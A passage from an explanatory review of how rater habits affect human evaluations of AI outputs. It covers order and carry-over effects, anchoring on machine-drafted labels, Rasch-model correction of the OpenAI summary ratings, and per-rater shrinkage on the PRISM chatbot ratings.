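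The evidence for this decline is weaker than it looks. The researchers shuffled the tweets once, and all 15 raters of a batch saw the same order, so only 60 different tweets appeared in any given position. If milder tweets happened to come late, raters would use the labels less often over the batch even if their judgment never changed. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that faulty randomisation could have caused the slope. Their standard errors also match those for 44,550 independent labels, but the 15 labels of each tweet are not independent, because they all depend on what that tweet says. If the share of raters who call a tweet hateful has a standard deviation of 30 points across tweets, chance would typically produce a rise or fall of about 2 points over the batch, not much less than the 2.8 observed. The decline in offensive labels is somewhat harder to attribute to chance.

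If the decline is real, it could come from fatigue or from the earlier tweets. Tired raters may stop looking for reasons to flag a tweet. Or raters who have just read twenty vile tweets may find a merely rude one harmless, which would be a contrast effect with the early tweets as the anchor. Beck and colleagues lean towards fatigue, because the decline didn't vary with the layout of the questions in the way expected from context effects.

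Fatigue doesn't fit well either. In two of the five layouts, raters answered one question for all 50 tweets and then the other question for the same 50, so they should have been most tired on the second pass. When the hate-speech question came second, hateful labels fell by about 6 points over the pass, the steepest fall for that label in any layout. But when the offensive-language question came second, offensive labels fell by less than 1 point, which wasn't significant. Giving each rater a different order would help distinguish fatigue from contrast. If raters were tiring, a tweet's position should affect its label regardless of which tweets came before it, whereas a contrast effect should depend on how severe those tweets were.

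Layout had a larger effect than position. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) collected these labels for *Annotation Sensitivity* and randomly assigned raters to the five layouts. The share of hateful labels was 26.8% when both questions appeared on one screen and 33.5% when raters first went through all the tweets looking only for hate speech.

Kern and colleagues then trained a separate copy of BERT, an early language model, on the labels from each layout. On a test set that combined all five layouts, the models' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on "yes" and "no" cases) ranged from 0.772 to 0.802 for offensive language and from 0.681 to 0.704 for hate speech. The models were about equally accurate but did not always flag the same tweets. For offensive language, agreement between pairs of models ranged from 0.679 to 0.901, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

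No layout was clearly best, and Kern and colleagues recommend using several. The models did not do better on test labels collected with the same layout as their training labels, so they had not simply learned that layout's peculiarities. The study did not test whether the decline over a batch affects trained models.

### Reference replies and machine-made drafts

An example shown next to an item can influence ratings too. In *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020) asked 77 crowd workers to rate chatbot replies for readability and coherence, using any numbers they liked. About half also saw a reference reply with a score of 100. When both questions were on one screen, ratings averaged 72.94 with the reference and 58.92 without it. With one question per screen, the averages were 69.02 and 61.25.

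The reference mostly made raters more consistent with one another. Consistency rose most for coherence rated on its own screen, from 0.151 to 0.727 out of a maximum of 1. It fell slightly for readability rated on its own screen, from 0.874 to 0.835.

Anchoring could explain the higher ratings, but the reference also gave people useful information. On a scale without limits, people can't interpret a 60 until they know what 100 stands for. Santhanam and colleagues always displayed the number and the reply together, so they couldn't tell which one changed the ratings. Greater consistency also doesn't show that the ratings became more accurate, because people drawn towards the same number will agree more even if that number is a poor guide.

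Machine-drafted labels have made this problem more pressing. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 410 raters gave more than 7,000 labels in response to subjective questions. Some raters saw a language model's suggestions before answering. The suggestions made them more confident but no faster, and moved their labels towards the model's. Using such labels to grade the model partly compares it with itself. When the researchers did this, the model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was up to 0.56 higher for some labels than when they used labels from unassisted raters.

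Drafts can still help skilled raters. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (*MQM Re-Annotation*, 2025) gave professional translators a language model's list of errors in a translation and let them delete, change or add to it. The resulting ratings were generally closer than ratings made from scratch to those that people had made and rechecked without a machine. This is better evidence than agreement among raters who all saw the same draft, because copying the draft wouldn't bring them closer to the machine-free ratings.

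Riley and colleagues also planted false errors in one document per language pair. Raters left 12.8% of them unchanged for Chinese to English and 24.8% for English to German. One rater left 78.8% unchanged, so a low average can include a rater who accepts most false errors.

Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, found that giving raters AI-drafted error marks lowered the average translation score from 81.8 to 76.7. The marks may have revealed real errors or just drawn attention to faults. To check whether raters accepted the drafts blindly, they damaged some translations and left the damage unmarked in the drafts. Raters with drafts marked the damage 71% of the time, compared with 56% for raters without them. However, raters with drafts were less likely to score the damaged version below the original (76% compared with 86%). They edited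 the drafts as much at the end of the task as at the start, so they didn't seem to grow more dependent on them.

In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), by Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2,784 participants checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. They believed an AI had supplied the figures, though the researchers had written them. Participants caught 82% of mistyped numbers but only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the task's rules to spot. Those who had to type in the right value after rejecting a figure missed more errors, but they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy didn't fall.

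People with favourable views of AI missed more errors, and a bonus for the most accurate 10% made no clear difference. Whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong had no lasting effect on how participants treated the next seven, so trust in the supposed AI didn't carry over the way scores did in the translation data. Because every participant saw suggestions, the experiment can't show how many errors people would have made without them.

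### Random orders and practice items

Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each rater a separate random order, so that a translation that follows an excellent one for one rater may follow a poor one for another. Suppose the carry-over coefficient is 0.06 and 15 raters have all just seen an item that they score one standard deviation above average. Their average for the next item will be 0.06 standard deviations too high. If each rater has a separate order, the typical error in the average falls to 0.06/√15, or about 0.015. This argument rests on arithmetic, since neither Mathur and colleagues nor Beck and colleagues, who also recommend random ordering, directly compared shared and separate orders.

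*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) had people score the same answers on several scales. Raters saw the answers in a newly shuffled order each session, with about a week between sessions to make them less likely to remember their earlier scores.

When each rater sees the items in a different random order, carry-over still affects each person's ratings, but the errors differ between raters, and a researcher may mistake the resulting disagreement for a difference of opinion. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), raters scored texts in random order from 0 (objective) to 100 (subjective). One rater felt that, after several subjective texts in a row, they had started looking for signs of objectivity and rated the next texts as more objective than they otherwise would have.

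Random order also does not correct a shift that affects the whole session. If tired raters flag fewer tweets, shuffling spreads the missed cases evenly over the tweets, but the overall flagging rate stays too low. *AMEL* (2026) found a comparable effect in automated judges that answered 21 yes/no items in one conversation. When items with expected answers of "yes" and "no" alternated, the judges' answers showed no significant drift with position but still leaned towards "no" overall.

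Because carry-over is stronger at the start of a batch, an evaluator could have raters begin with practice items and discard those scores. A handful is unlikely to be enough, because good workers' carry-over coefficient was still 0.032 in the middle third of the translation batches, after more than 33 sentences. Adding more items may also bring the decline that appeared in the hate-speech labels, so the evaluator has to weigh practice against tiredness.

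In another of Wang and Pananjady's experiments, people gave more similar scores to small and large circles at the start of a sequence than at the end, apparently because they were saving the extremes of the scale for later. Practice items that cover the full range of quality could reduce this caution, but using only excellent ones would probably make raters too harsh, as the large circles did.

### Standardising and algorithms for sequential scores

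Standardising, which can correct for a rater's severity and use of the scale, leaves carry-over in place. Suppose a rater's scores follow the earlier rating equation, here without noise:

score = a + b × quality + c × previous score.

If the rater's mean is m and standard deviation is s, the standardised scores follow

standardised score = (a + cm − m)/s + (b/s) × quality + c × previous standardised score.

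The constant and the effect of quality have changed, but the carry-over coefficient is still c. The translation data illustrate this, because Mathur and colleagues standardised all the scores before measuring carry-over.

An analyst could instead estimate c and subtract c times the previous score from each rating. But if all raters see the items in the same order, an estimate that controls for the raters' average will be too low, for the reason given above. Giving each rater a different order would improve the estimate, though it would also reduce the need for the correction.

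Wang and Pananjady developed an algorithm for a different situation, in which raters judge each item against those they have seen so far. Their model assumes that the item in position t gets a score of

r/(t + 1) + noise,

where r is its rank among the first t items, counting from the worst. The first item always has rank 1 and so gets about 1/2, whatever its quality.

Suppose five items arrive in the order worst, third-worst, second-best, best, second-worst. Without noise, their scores are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and 2/6. The last item has the lowest raw score, although the first one is worse. The algorithm goes through the items in order and inserts each one at the rank that best fits its score. For the last item, 2/6 corresponds to rank 2 out of 5, so the algorithm correctly places it just above the worst.

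People do make this kind of mistake. Of 50 participants who saw circles in this order, 25 correctly remembered that the last circle was larger than the first, but 16 of those 25 had given it the same or a lower rating.

The algorithm had mixed results on human ratings. It improved on the raw scores in the experiment with this order. In the experiment that began with five small or large circles, it helped only after the researchers adjusted it to assume that people already had some idea of the range of sizes. When participants saw five circles in every possible order, the raw scores already gave a good ranking, and the algorithm overcorrected them.

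Wang and Pananjady advise against using the algorithm unconditionally and suggest it as a prompt to re-examine doubtful cases. It would be poorly suited to translation scores because it assumes that contrast lowered the scores of items that followed good ones, and raises them to compensate. Translation scores showed assimilation instead, so the correction could make them less accurate.

### Current translation evaluations

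Translation evaluation methods have changed since 2017. According to *Beyond Prompts* (2026), the standard methods at WMT, the field's main annual competition, now require raters to mark the errors in a translation. In Error Span Annotation, one of these methods, raters grade each error as minor or major and then score the translation from 0 to 100. Because raters have just marked the errors, their scores should depend less on the score they gave the previous translation, but confirming this would require repeating the 2017 analysis on the new ratings.

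For its 2026 competition, WMT (2026) announced a contrastive evaluation, in which raters see several systems' translations together. This makes comparison a deliberate part of the task rather than a side effect of the order in which items appear. The other translations shown can still make each one look better or worse, but they are now translations of the same text. WMT also planned to sample weaker systems less and less as the evaluation went on, so later raters would see better translations on average, which could make them stricter.

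The competition used Pearmut, a rating platform with tutorials and attention checks. In *Pearmut*, Zouhar and Kocmi (2026) cite the 2017 findings as a reason to order items carefully. One of the platform's settings picks each new item at random from those still unrated. Zouhar and Kocmi warn that this doesn't guarantee balance, because a pessimistic rater may happen to see one system more often than others.

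Random order also helps most when several people rate each item, but at WMT usually only one person does. The 2026 ratings cover 48 systems and more than 100,000 items, but *In the Blind* (2026) reports that only 19.2% of the translated segments had more than one rating. Carry-over should largely cancel out in a system's overall score, which averages many segments, but it remains in the scores of segments rated only once.

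## Seven-point summary scores: separating strict and cautious raters from weak summaries

Examination boards have long had to work out whether a low score reflects a strict rater or a weak essay, and psychometricians have developed models that estimate the quality of the work and the habits of the raters together. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied one of these models to a well-known set of AI ratings and got a different ranking of the systems.

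The ratings come from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). Researchers at OpenAI used human preferences to train language models to summarize Reddit posts, then tested the models on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Fifteen raters scored news summaries from 19 sources, including human writers, the first three sentences of each article (known as lead-3), several versions of OpenAI's models, and T5, a Google model trained on news summaries.

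The public dataset from OpenAI's *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020) contains 6,312 ratings of summaries of 639 articles. In each rating, one rater scored one summary from 1 to 7 on four Likert items: coverage of important information, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. This gives about 25,000 individual scores.

### Agreement and the pile-up at 7

Only 371 summaries, roughly 6% of the total, had two or more raters. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used them to calculate quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. A two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap. Kappa was 0.50 for accuracy, 0.48 for coverage, 0.47 for overall quality and 0.31 for coherence, which the researchers describe as poor to moderate.

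Kappa is low partly because most raters gave so many 7s, especially for accuracy and coherence. Suppose two raters score 100 summaries. They both give a 7 to 85 of them and a 5 to five of them. They disagree on the other ten, where each rater gives five 7s and five 5s. They agree on 90% of the summaries, but two people giving 90% 7s and 10% 5s at random would agree on 82%, so kappa is only 0.44. In the real data, pairs of accuracy scores matched exactly 68.5% of the time.

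The 7s could reflect leniency, but the scoring guide also made them more likely. It defined a 7 for accuracy as "no incorrect statements or misleading implications" and allowed at most a 5 if the summary added anything, however small, that wasn't in the article. A summary that copies whole sentences can easily earn a 7, and raters have little reason to give a 6.

Low agreement doesn't necessarily mean the ratings are bad. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) points out that a strict rater and a lenient one should give the same comment different scores. The model works only if each rater is consistent enough for a single severity estimate to describe them well.

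### The many-facet Rasch model

The basic Rasch model describes how performance on a test item depends on the examinee's ability and the item's difficulty. The many-facet version adds other influences on the score, such as raters and scoring criteria (Eckes, 2009, *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement*). Researchers now also use it in AI evaluation. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies it to hate-speech ratings, and *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to both human raters and automated judges.

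The model predicts how a rater chooses between two neighbouring scores, k − 1 and k:

log(probability of k / probability of k − 1) = quality − item difficulty − severity − threshold for k.

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of giving the higher score. At 0 the two scores are equally likely, and each extra unit, called a logit, multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Every term on the right is in logits.

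Quality is the summary's latent quality. Item difficulty is how hard it is for a summary to score well on a particular question. Coverage has a higher difficulty than coherence if raters score it less generously. A rater's severity lowers the odds of the higher score at every step of the scale. The six thresholds on a seven-point scale mark where a rater moves from one score to the next.

Suppose the thresholds are −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 and the item difficulty is 0. A strict rater has a severity of 1, and a lenient rater has a severity of −1. The strict rater gives a summary a 5. A quality of about 2 fits this score best:

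- For a 5 rather than a 4, the log odds are 2 − 0 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so a 5 is about 1.6 times as likely as a 4.
- For a 6 rather than a 5, they are 2 − 0 − 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so a 6 is only about 0.6 times as likely as a 5.

If the lenient rater gives another summary a 5, the same calculation gives an estimated quality of about 0. The two summaries have the same raw score, but their estimated qualities differ by two logits. The lenient rater would most likely have given the better summary a 7, and the strict rater would most likely have given the worse one a 3.

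However, one score is weak evidence, because the strict rater would also give a 5 about a quarter of the time to a summary of quality 1 or 3. The model reduces this uncertainty by combining all the scores for a summary, and it estimates each rater's severity from all the scores that rater has given.

### How thresholds reveal central tendency

Both raters in the example have the same thresholds. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish instead estimated separate thresholds for each rater, which makes central tendency visible.

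A cautious rater might give a 4 to everything from fairly poor to fairly good summaries. A summary has to be quite bad to get a 3 from this rater, so the threshold between 3 and 4 is low. It has to be quite good to get a 5, so the threshold between 4 and 5 is high. A rater who overuses the middle of the scale therefore has widely spaced thresholds.

The table shows the most likely score from three raters with a severity of 0.

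| Rater | Thresholds | Quality −2 | Quality 0 | Quality 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Cautious | −5, −3, −1, 1, 3, 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Extreme | −1.25, −0.75, −0.25, 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 | 1 | 4 | 7 |

Doubling the spacing between a rater's thresholds has the same effect as halving the slope in the simpler rating equation given earlier. It also doubles the thresholds' standard deviation, which can therefore serve as a measure of the rater's central tendency.

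Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe the spacing of thresholds in two conflicting ways. They write that raters who avoid high or low scores have thresholds closer together, but also that a larger standard deviation indicates central tendency. The second statement is correct and is the one they use to interpret their results. Eckes and Jin (2021) give the same derivation in *Measuring Rater Centrality Effects in Writing Assessment*.

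Rater 10 stood out as both strict and cautious, with very widely spaced thresholds for many of the sources. Raters 4 and 12 also tended to be strict, while raters 2, 6 and 8 were consistently lenient. Some threshold estimates are unreliable, though. If a rater almost never gives a 2 or a 3, the data contain little information about that rater's threshold between them. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also acknowledge that small samples may have made many of the estimates noisy.

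Eckes and Jin use a model that needs less data. All raters share one set of thresholds, and each rater has one number that stretches or shrinks them. The cautious rater in the table would have a value of 2 and the extreme rater a value of 0.5. On a seven-point scale, the model needs one extra estimate per rater instead of the five needed for separate thresholds.

Jin and Eckes (2022), in *Detecting Rater Centrality Effects in Performance Assessments*, report earlier work in which correcting for central tendency as well as severity, rather than severity alone, moved examinees by an average of about five places in a writing test and three in a speaking test. In their own simulations, the standard deviation of the thresholds worked well for detecting cautious raters, particularly with many examinees and scoring criteria. The standard deviation of a rater's raw scores also worked well, so an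 evaluator can look for cautious raters without fitting a model, as long as the raters have scored similar material.

### The ranking before and after adjustment

Stiennon and colleagues reported these averages for the overall quality of the news article summaries. The feedback models were trained on people's preferences about Reddit summaries.

| Source of the summaries | Mean overall score | Average length in characters |
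|---|---|---|
| Lead-3 | 6.23 | 475 |
| T5 | 5.92 | 316 |
| Human-written | 5.54 | 314 |
| OpenAI model trained on news summaries | 5.40 | 300 |
| Larger feedback model | 5.25 | 175 |
| Smaller feedback model | 4.86 | 166 |

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish averaged all four items instead of using overall quality alone. T5 again ranked first among the models, followed by an OpenAI model trained on news summaries and then the larger feedback model. After they adjusted for the raters, two feedback models came first.

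They attribute the change to differences between raters, who were lenient for some sources and unusually harsh or cautious for others. In particular, strict and cautious raters, including rater 10, had scored the larger feedback model. If this is right, models that had learned to summarise Reddit posts beat T5 at the task T5 was trained for, and the raw scores hid this important success.

But some of the change appeared before any correction for raters. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted a model with no rater terms, using the rounded average of each summary's ratings. In that ranking, the larger feedback model had already moved above the OpenAI model trained on news summaries and was just below T5. Something other than the rater correction must have caused this part of the change, perhaps the rounding or the conversion of scores into logits.

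The conversion is a plausible cause because there were so many 7s. If a summary gets a 7 on every item, a higher estimate of its quality always fits the scores better. The software therefore needs a rule for assigning a finite value, and that rule most affects sources with many perfect scores.

### Whether the sources share a common scale

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the model separately for each of the 19 sources. This is a problem because the equation depends only on differences between quality and severity. Adding 1 to every summary's quality and every rater's severity leaves the predictions unchanged, so each fit needs an arbitrary zero point, commonly chosen by setting the average severity to 0.

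Suppose sources A and B are equally good, but all of A's raters have a severity of 1 and all of B's have a severity of −1. If each fit sets its own raters' average severity to 0, A comes out two logits worse than B, so the adjustment hasn't removed the difference between the raters. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish don't describe any step that puts the 19 fits on a common scale. They also found that the same rater's estimated severity varied from source to source, but differing zero points could produce that variation even if the rater's actual severity never changed.

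Separate fits would be less of a problem if the same people had scored every source. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish write that most raters evaluated all 19 summaries of each article they worked on. If so, a strict rater would have lowered the scores of all 19 sources by similar amounts, and severity could hardly explain why the ranking changed. But 6,312 ratings of 639 articles come to fewer than ten per article, so the design was probably less even. Larger differences in raters between sources would increase the need for a severity correction and make separate fits less able to provide one.

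A single model for all the summaries would avoid the problem. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried to include the source as another term but couldn't estimate the model. One likely reason is that each summary comes from only one source, so a bonus for the source is indistinguishable from higher quality in all its summaries. An analyst could leave out the source term, fit all the summaries together, and then average the estimated qualities for each source. *VetScore* (2026) used a joint fit of this kind for claims in answers to veterinary questions, and placed every claim and every rater on one scale of potential harm. For the summaries, a joint fit would have to assume that a rater is equally strict with all 19 sources.

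### The need for overlap between raters

A joint fit also works only if raters have scored some of the same summaries. Otherwise, a low average could mean either a strict rater or weak summaries. The translation study described earlier resolved this ambiguity with a shared set. Two raters, A and B, can also be linked indirectly through a third, C, who shares some summaries with A and others with B.

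The 371 shared summaries in OpenAI's data average about 20 per source. Connecting 15 raters takes at least 14 shared summaries if each has two raters, so the separate fits had few beyond the minimum. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish argue that scoring different summaries of the same article also linked raters. Those links can't help much when a fit covers only one source, because such a fit normally contains only one summary of each article.

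Assigning summaries at random can partly replace overlap, since every rater then gets summaries of about the same average quality. But each rater scored only about 22 summaries per source on average, and some scored fewer. With 22 summaries, chance alone would typically shift their average quality by about 0.2 standard deviations. The rater's severity and the spacing of six thresholds also have to be estimated from these few scores, most of which are high.

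For future studies, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend using three to five raters per output and ensuring that no group of raters works on a separate set. An option that needs fewer ratings is to give everyone a small common set, as in the translation study. OpenAI did something similar in another part of its project, where raters chose between two summaries and about 10–20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool.

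### Independent evidence for the new ranking

Without an independent measure of the summaries' quality, we can't tell directly which ranking is better. The most relevant evidence is Stiennon and colleagues' analysis of length. Longer summaries tended to score higher, and the larger feedback model's summaries were little more than half as long as T5's. When the researchers compared summaries of similar length, the feedback model nearly matched T5. This suggests that its raw average was low partly because its summaries were short, but it doesn't support ranking the model above T5.

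Stiennon and colleagues were surprised that raters preferred the first three sentences of an article to a summary written by a person, so they read some of the summaries to check whether the low scores were deserved. In 20 of the 143 cases they examined, the human-written summary scored at least three points lower. Thirteen of those 20 summaries left out a key point, often because the writer had assumed that readers would see the headline, and ten contained information that wasn't in the article. The raters therefore had good reasons for most of these scores, but those reasons couldn't have been identified by fitting a statistical model to the scores alone.

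A better test of the adjustment would be to hide one rating of each shared summary and see whether the adjusted estimates predict it better than the raw scores do. An analyst could also compare the feedback models with T5 using only pairs of summaries that the same person scored for the same article, so that the rater's severity would affect both scores. OpenAI has released the data, so both tests may be possible, although the number of suitable pairs could be small. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their results a proof of concept rather than a definitive analysis.

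### Severity that changes over time

The models described so far give each rater a fixed severity. But severity can drift and needs monitoring, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) notes. If raters become stricter over several months, an evaluator will underestimate newer systems tested later.

In its comparison task, OpenAI checked whether raters' standards were shifting. Most batches included comparisons between the same two sources, and the researchers tracked how often raters preferred one to the other, which stayed roughly constant. This check can detect changes in what raters prefer, but not a general rise in strictness, which would affect both summaries in a pair. To detect that in scores, an evaluator would need to have raters score some of the same outputs throughout the project.

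Statisticians have also modeled changes in how raters score. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) cites two such models. Uto's (2022) model of severity drift treats a rater's severity in one period as their severity in the previous period plus a small change. Jin and Eckes's (2026) model allows a rater to be strict about awarding some scores and lenient about others. Huang (2023) proposed a model for the effects of rating order in *Modeling Rating Order Effects Under Item Response Theory Models for Rater-Mediated Assessments*.

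Mignemi and colleagues' own model lets severity depend on the item the rater has just seen:

severity for the current item = coefficient × quality of the previous item + random variation.

They call this anchoring, but it is carry-over with the sign reversed, because the coefficient acts on severity instead of the score. A positive coefficient therefore means contrast, and a negative one means assimilation. Each rater has a separate coefficient, so some raters in a group can show contrast while others show assimilation.

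The model was tested on data from 100 people who each rated ten odours for qualities such as pleasantness and familiarity. The original study included the same two odours in every set to connect the raters. Some people's estimated coefficients were above 1 or below −1, but the 95% intervals included zero, so the data don't establish carry-over for any of them.

The evidence for a practice effect was stronger. The model's measure of how sharply raters distinguished between odours rose from about 0.86 for the first odour to about 1.10 by the eighth or ninth. Adding both order effects improved the model only slightly, lowering WAIC, a measure of expected prediction error, by about 14 points. The earlier step of letting severity vary by odour, along with other odour-specific differences, had lowered it by about 1,500.

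Ten odours per person are too few to estimate each person's carry-over coefficient precisely. If carry-over in AI ratings is as weak as in the translation scores discussed earlier, an evaluator would probably need at least several hundred ratings from each rater to measure it.

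## The PRISM dataset: personal use of the scale, or no stable opinion?

In the last section's models, a rater's unusual scores come from steady habits. But a rater may have no settled opinion of an answer, and might score it differently a few minutes later. Two papers from 2026 offer these opposing explanations for the scores in PRISM, a public dataset of chatbot ratings.

### How PRISM and PluriHarms collected scores

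In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) describe the original dataset, for which they recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowd workers born in 75 countries. They matched the British and American groups to census data, but the whole sample still leaned towards white, Western and educated people. They asked each participant to hold six conversations with chatbots: two about anything, two about something that reflected the participant's values, and two about a controversial subject.

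In the first turn, a participant typed a prompt, saw up to four answers from different chatbots, and rated each one on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the position as a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number so people wouldn't anchor on it. The chatbot with the highest score continued the conversation, and from then on the participant rated two answers per turn, both from that chatbot. The researchers didn't define a good answer because they wanted personal judgments. They collected 68,371 scores, or about 46 per person.

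Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that such scores are noisier than rankings and harder to compare between people. Participants also wrote their own prompts, so two people rarely scored the same answer, and low scores may reflect either harsh rating or questions that chatbots answer badly.

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of harm ratings, avoids this problem. In the study, 100 people in the United States rated how harmful the same 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. They rated the requests themselves, not a chatbot's answers. They saw a question about the weather in Seattle as an example of a 0 and one about trafficking children as an example of a 100. The researchers deliberately included many borderline prompts.

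Everyone scored the same prompts, so differences between people's averages must come from the people, but they may still be differences of opinion. Someone who averages 70 may use high numbers freely, or may find more of the prompts harmful than others do.

### Estimating a personal offset and slope

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, treats the differences as personal ways of using the scale. The method, per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage, starts with a reward model trained on everyone's pooled PRISM preferences. It then assumes that

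rater's score = personal offset + personal slope × reward model's score + noise.

This is the rating equation given earlier, without carry-over and with the reward model's score standing in for latent quality. The estimation has five steps:

1. For each rater, find the offset and slope that best fit their scores.
2. Calculate how uncertain each estimate is. For the offset, the sampling variance is the variance of the noise divided by the rater's number of scores.
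3. Estimate how much raters truly differ, by taking the variance of all the fitted offsets and subtracting their average sampling variance.
4. Move each rater's offset towards the average offset, using the formula below.
5. Do the same for the slopes.

The formula in step 4 is

adjusted offset = weight × rater's own offset + (1 − weight) × average offset,

where

weight = true variance between raters / (true variance between raters + sampling variance).

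In PRISM, raters' true offsets had an estimated variance of 115.7, or a standard deviation of about 11 points. The noise had a standard deviation of 23.5 points, or a variance of about 552. Suppose two raters both appear to score 20 points below average, but one has given 5 scores and the other 50.

| | Rater with 5 scores | Rater with 50 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Rater's own offset, relative to the average | −20 | −20 |
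| Sampling variance | 552/5 ≈ 110 | 552/50 ≈ 11 |
| Weight | 115.7/(115.7 + 110) ≈ 0.51 | 115.7/(115.7 + 11) ≈ 0.91 |
| Adjusted offset | −10.2 | −18.3 |

Five low scores could easily come from a few bad answers or a bad mood, so the method counts only about half of the apparent harshness as real. With 50 scores, chance is a much less likely explanation, so the method counts nearly all of it.

### Gains in predicting a rater's scores

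Raj tested the method on 1,394 PRISM raters with at least six scores each by predicting scores left out of the fit. The table shows the root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large misses.

| Prediction method | Error in points |
|---|---|
| Reward model without adjustment | 27.13 |
| One offset and slope for everybody | 25.52 |
| Separate offset and slope for each rater, no shrinkage | 23.73 |
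| Separate offset and slope for each rater, with shrinkage | 23.33 |

Shrinkage reduced the error by 8.58% on PRISM and 9.66% on PluriHarms, compared with using one offset and slope for everybody. On PRISM, Raj got most of the gain by adjusting only the offsets, which reduced the error by 7.46%. On PluriHarms, adjusting only the offsets or only the slopes made predictions worse, and the error fell only when he adjusted both.

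The PRISM figure is probably somewhat too high. Raj split each rater's scores at random, so the method could be fitted to some scores from a conversation and tested on others from the same conversation, which shared a topic and often a chatbot. When he left out whole conversations, the gain fell to 5.88%. On that stricter test, a rival method, P-GenRM, which groups users with similar preferences, achieved 8.13%. When Raj fitted his method to earlier scores and predicted later ones, the gain was 7.55%, so raters' habits seem to have lasted at least through the study.

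The method needs at least five scores per rater to beat the common offset and slope, and with about three it does worse. Without shrinkage, separate estimates need about 20 scores per rater just to match the common offset and slope. Even in the full data, predictions became less accurate for 28% of raters. Shrinkage moves the estimates for raters with few scores furthest towards the average, and Raj recommends checking whether this affects minority groups in particular.

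The gain also depends on the type of scale. On MultiPref, where raters choose among five ordered options, Raj's formula predicted a gain of about 18%, but the actual gain was 0.5%. The method assumes that differences between raters follow a bell curve, which ratings on a five-option scale fit poorly. An evaluator who uses a five-point Likert item therefore shouldn't expect the gains seen on 100-point sliders.

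Personal characteristics were a poor substitute for a rater's own scores in estimating the offset. Of the six that Raj examined, including age, education and political orientation, only gender was clearly related to it, and gender explained only 1.8% of the variance. The statistical version of the vignette correction relies on such characteristics, so it would miss almost all of these differences.

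All these gains are in predicting ratings, and they don't show that a chatbot trained on corrected scores behaves better. For almost every rater, the adjustment can't change which of two answers the method predicts they will prefer, because adding an offset and multiplying by a positive slope leaves the order unchanged. Accuracy in predicting the preferred answer was 68.34% with and without shrinkage.

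Raj also reports two small training experiments with encouraging results. In one, a chatbot's reward collapsed as training moved it away from its starting point, but not when he corrected the rewards. In the other, he relabelled preference data with corrected rewards and trained new models on it. Accuracy on the choices of unseen users rose by about 9 percentage points for one model and 13 for another. These experiments measured a judge's rewards and agreement with existing choices, so people would still have to use the resulting chatbots to find out whether they are better.

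### Building rater habits into training

Developers can have a model learn the raters' habits during training instead of correcting the model afterwards. Gantt, Kane and White (2020), in *Natural Language Inference with Mixed Effects*, did this for a task where raters judge whether one sentence follows from another. Raters chose among three labels in one dataset and used a slider in the other.

They compared three models. The first did not use the rater's identity. The second learned an offset for each rater and, for the slider, how readily that person used the ends. The third had a separate final layer for each rater, so it could also capture differences in how people interpreted the sentences. In the table, 0 means the model did no better than giving the same prediction for every pair of sentences, and 1 is the best possible result for a model that does not use the rater's identity.

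| Model | Labels, known raters | Slider, known raters | Labels, new raters | Slider, new raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the rater | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.31 |
| Learns personal offsets | 1.15 | 1.53 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| Has a separate layer for each rater | 1.17 | 1.42 | 0.42 | 0.05 |

Learning offsets helped a lot with known raters, especially on the slider. Separate layers gave no reliable further improvement. Gantt and colleagues conclude that raters differed mainly in how they used the scale rather than in how they understood the sentences, but note that another language model might pick up deeper differences. People may also disagree more deeply about chatbot answers on abortion or religion than about whether one sentence implies another.

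The results for new raters matter more for chatbots, since most users have never rated anything for the developer. The offset model, which removes raters' offsets and was meant to measure quality more cleanly, showed no reliable advantage for new raters, and on the slider it scored lower than the model that ignored the rater.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Leqi and colleagues (2026) invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years to talk to four chatbots without knowing which was which. The first was an ordinary model, and the second was the same model after training on everyone's pooled PRISM preferences. The third had also learned a numerical profile of each participant from that person's own preferences. The fourth was given a written description of the participant.

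On a 100-point scale, participants rated the pooled version 4.3 points above the ordinary model and the personal version 5.8 points above it. Learning about the individual added only about 1.5 points, so most of the benefit came from preferences that participants shared. Either their individual tastes differed little in ways the chatbot could use, or the 2023 scores contained little lasting information about those tastes. Both versions learned from pairs of answers, in which a rater's offset cancels out, so the experiment provides little evidence about correcting harsh scores.

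### The argument that many ratings express no opinion

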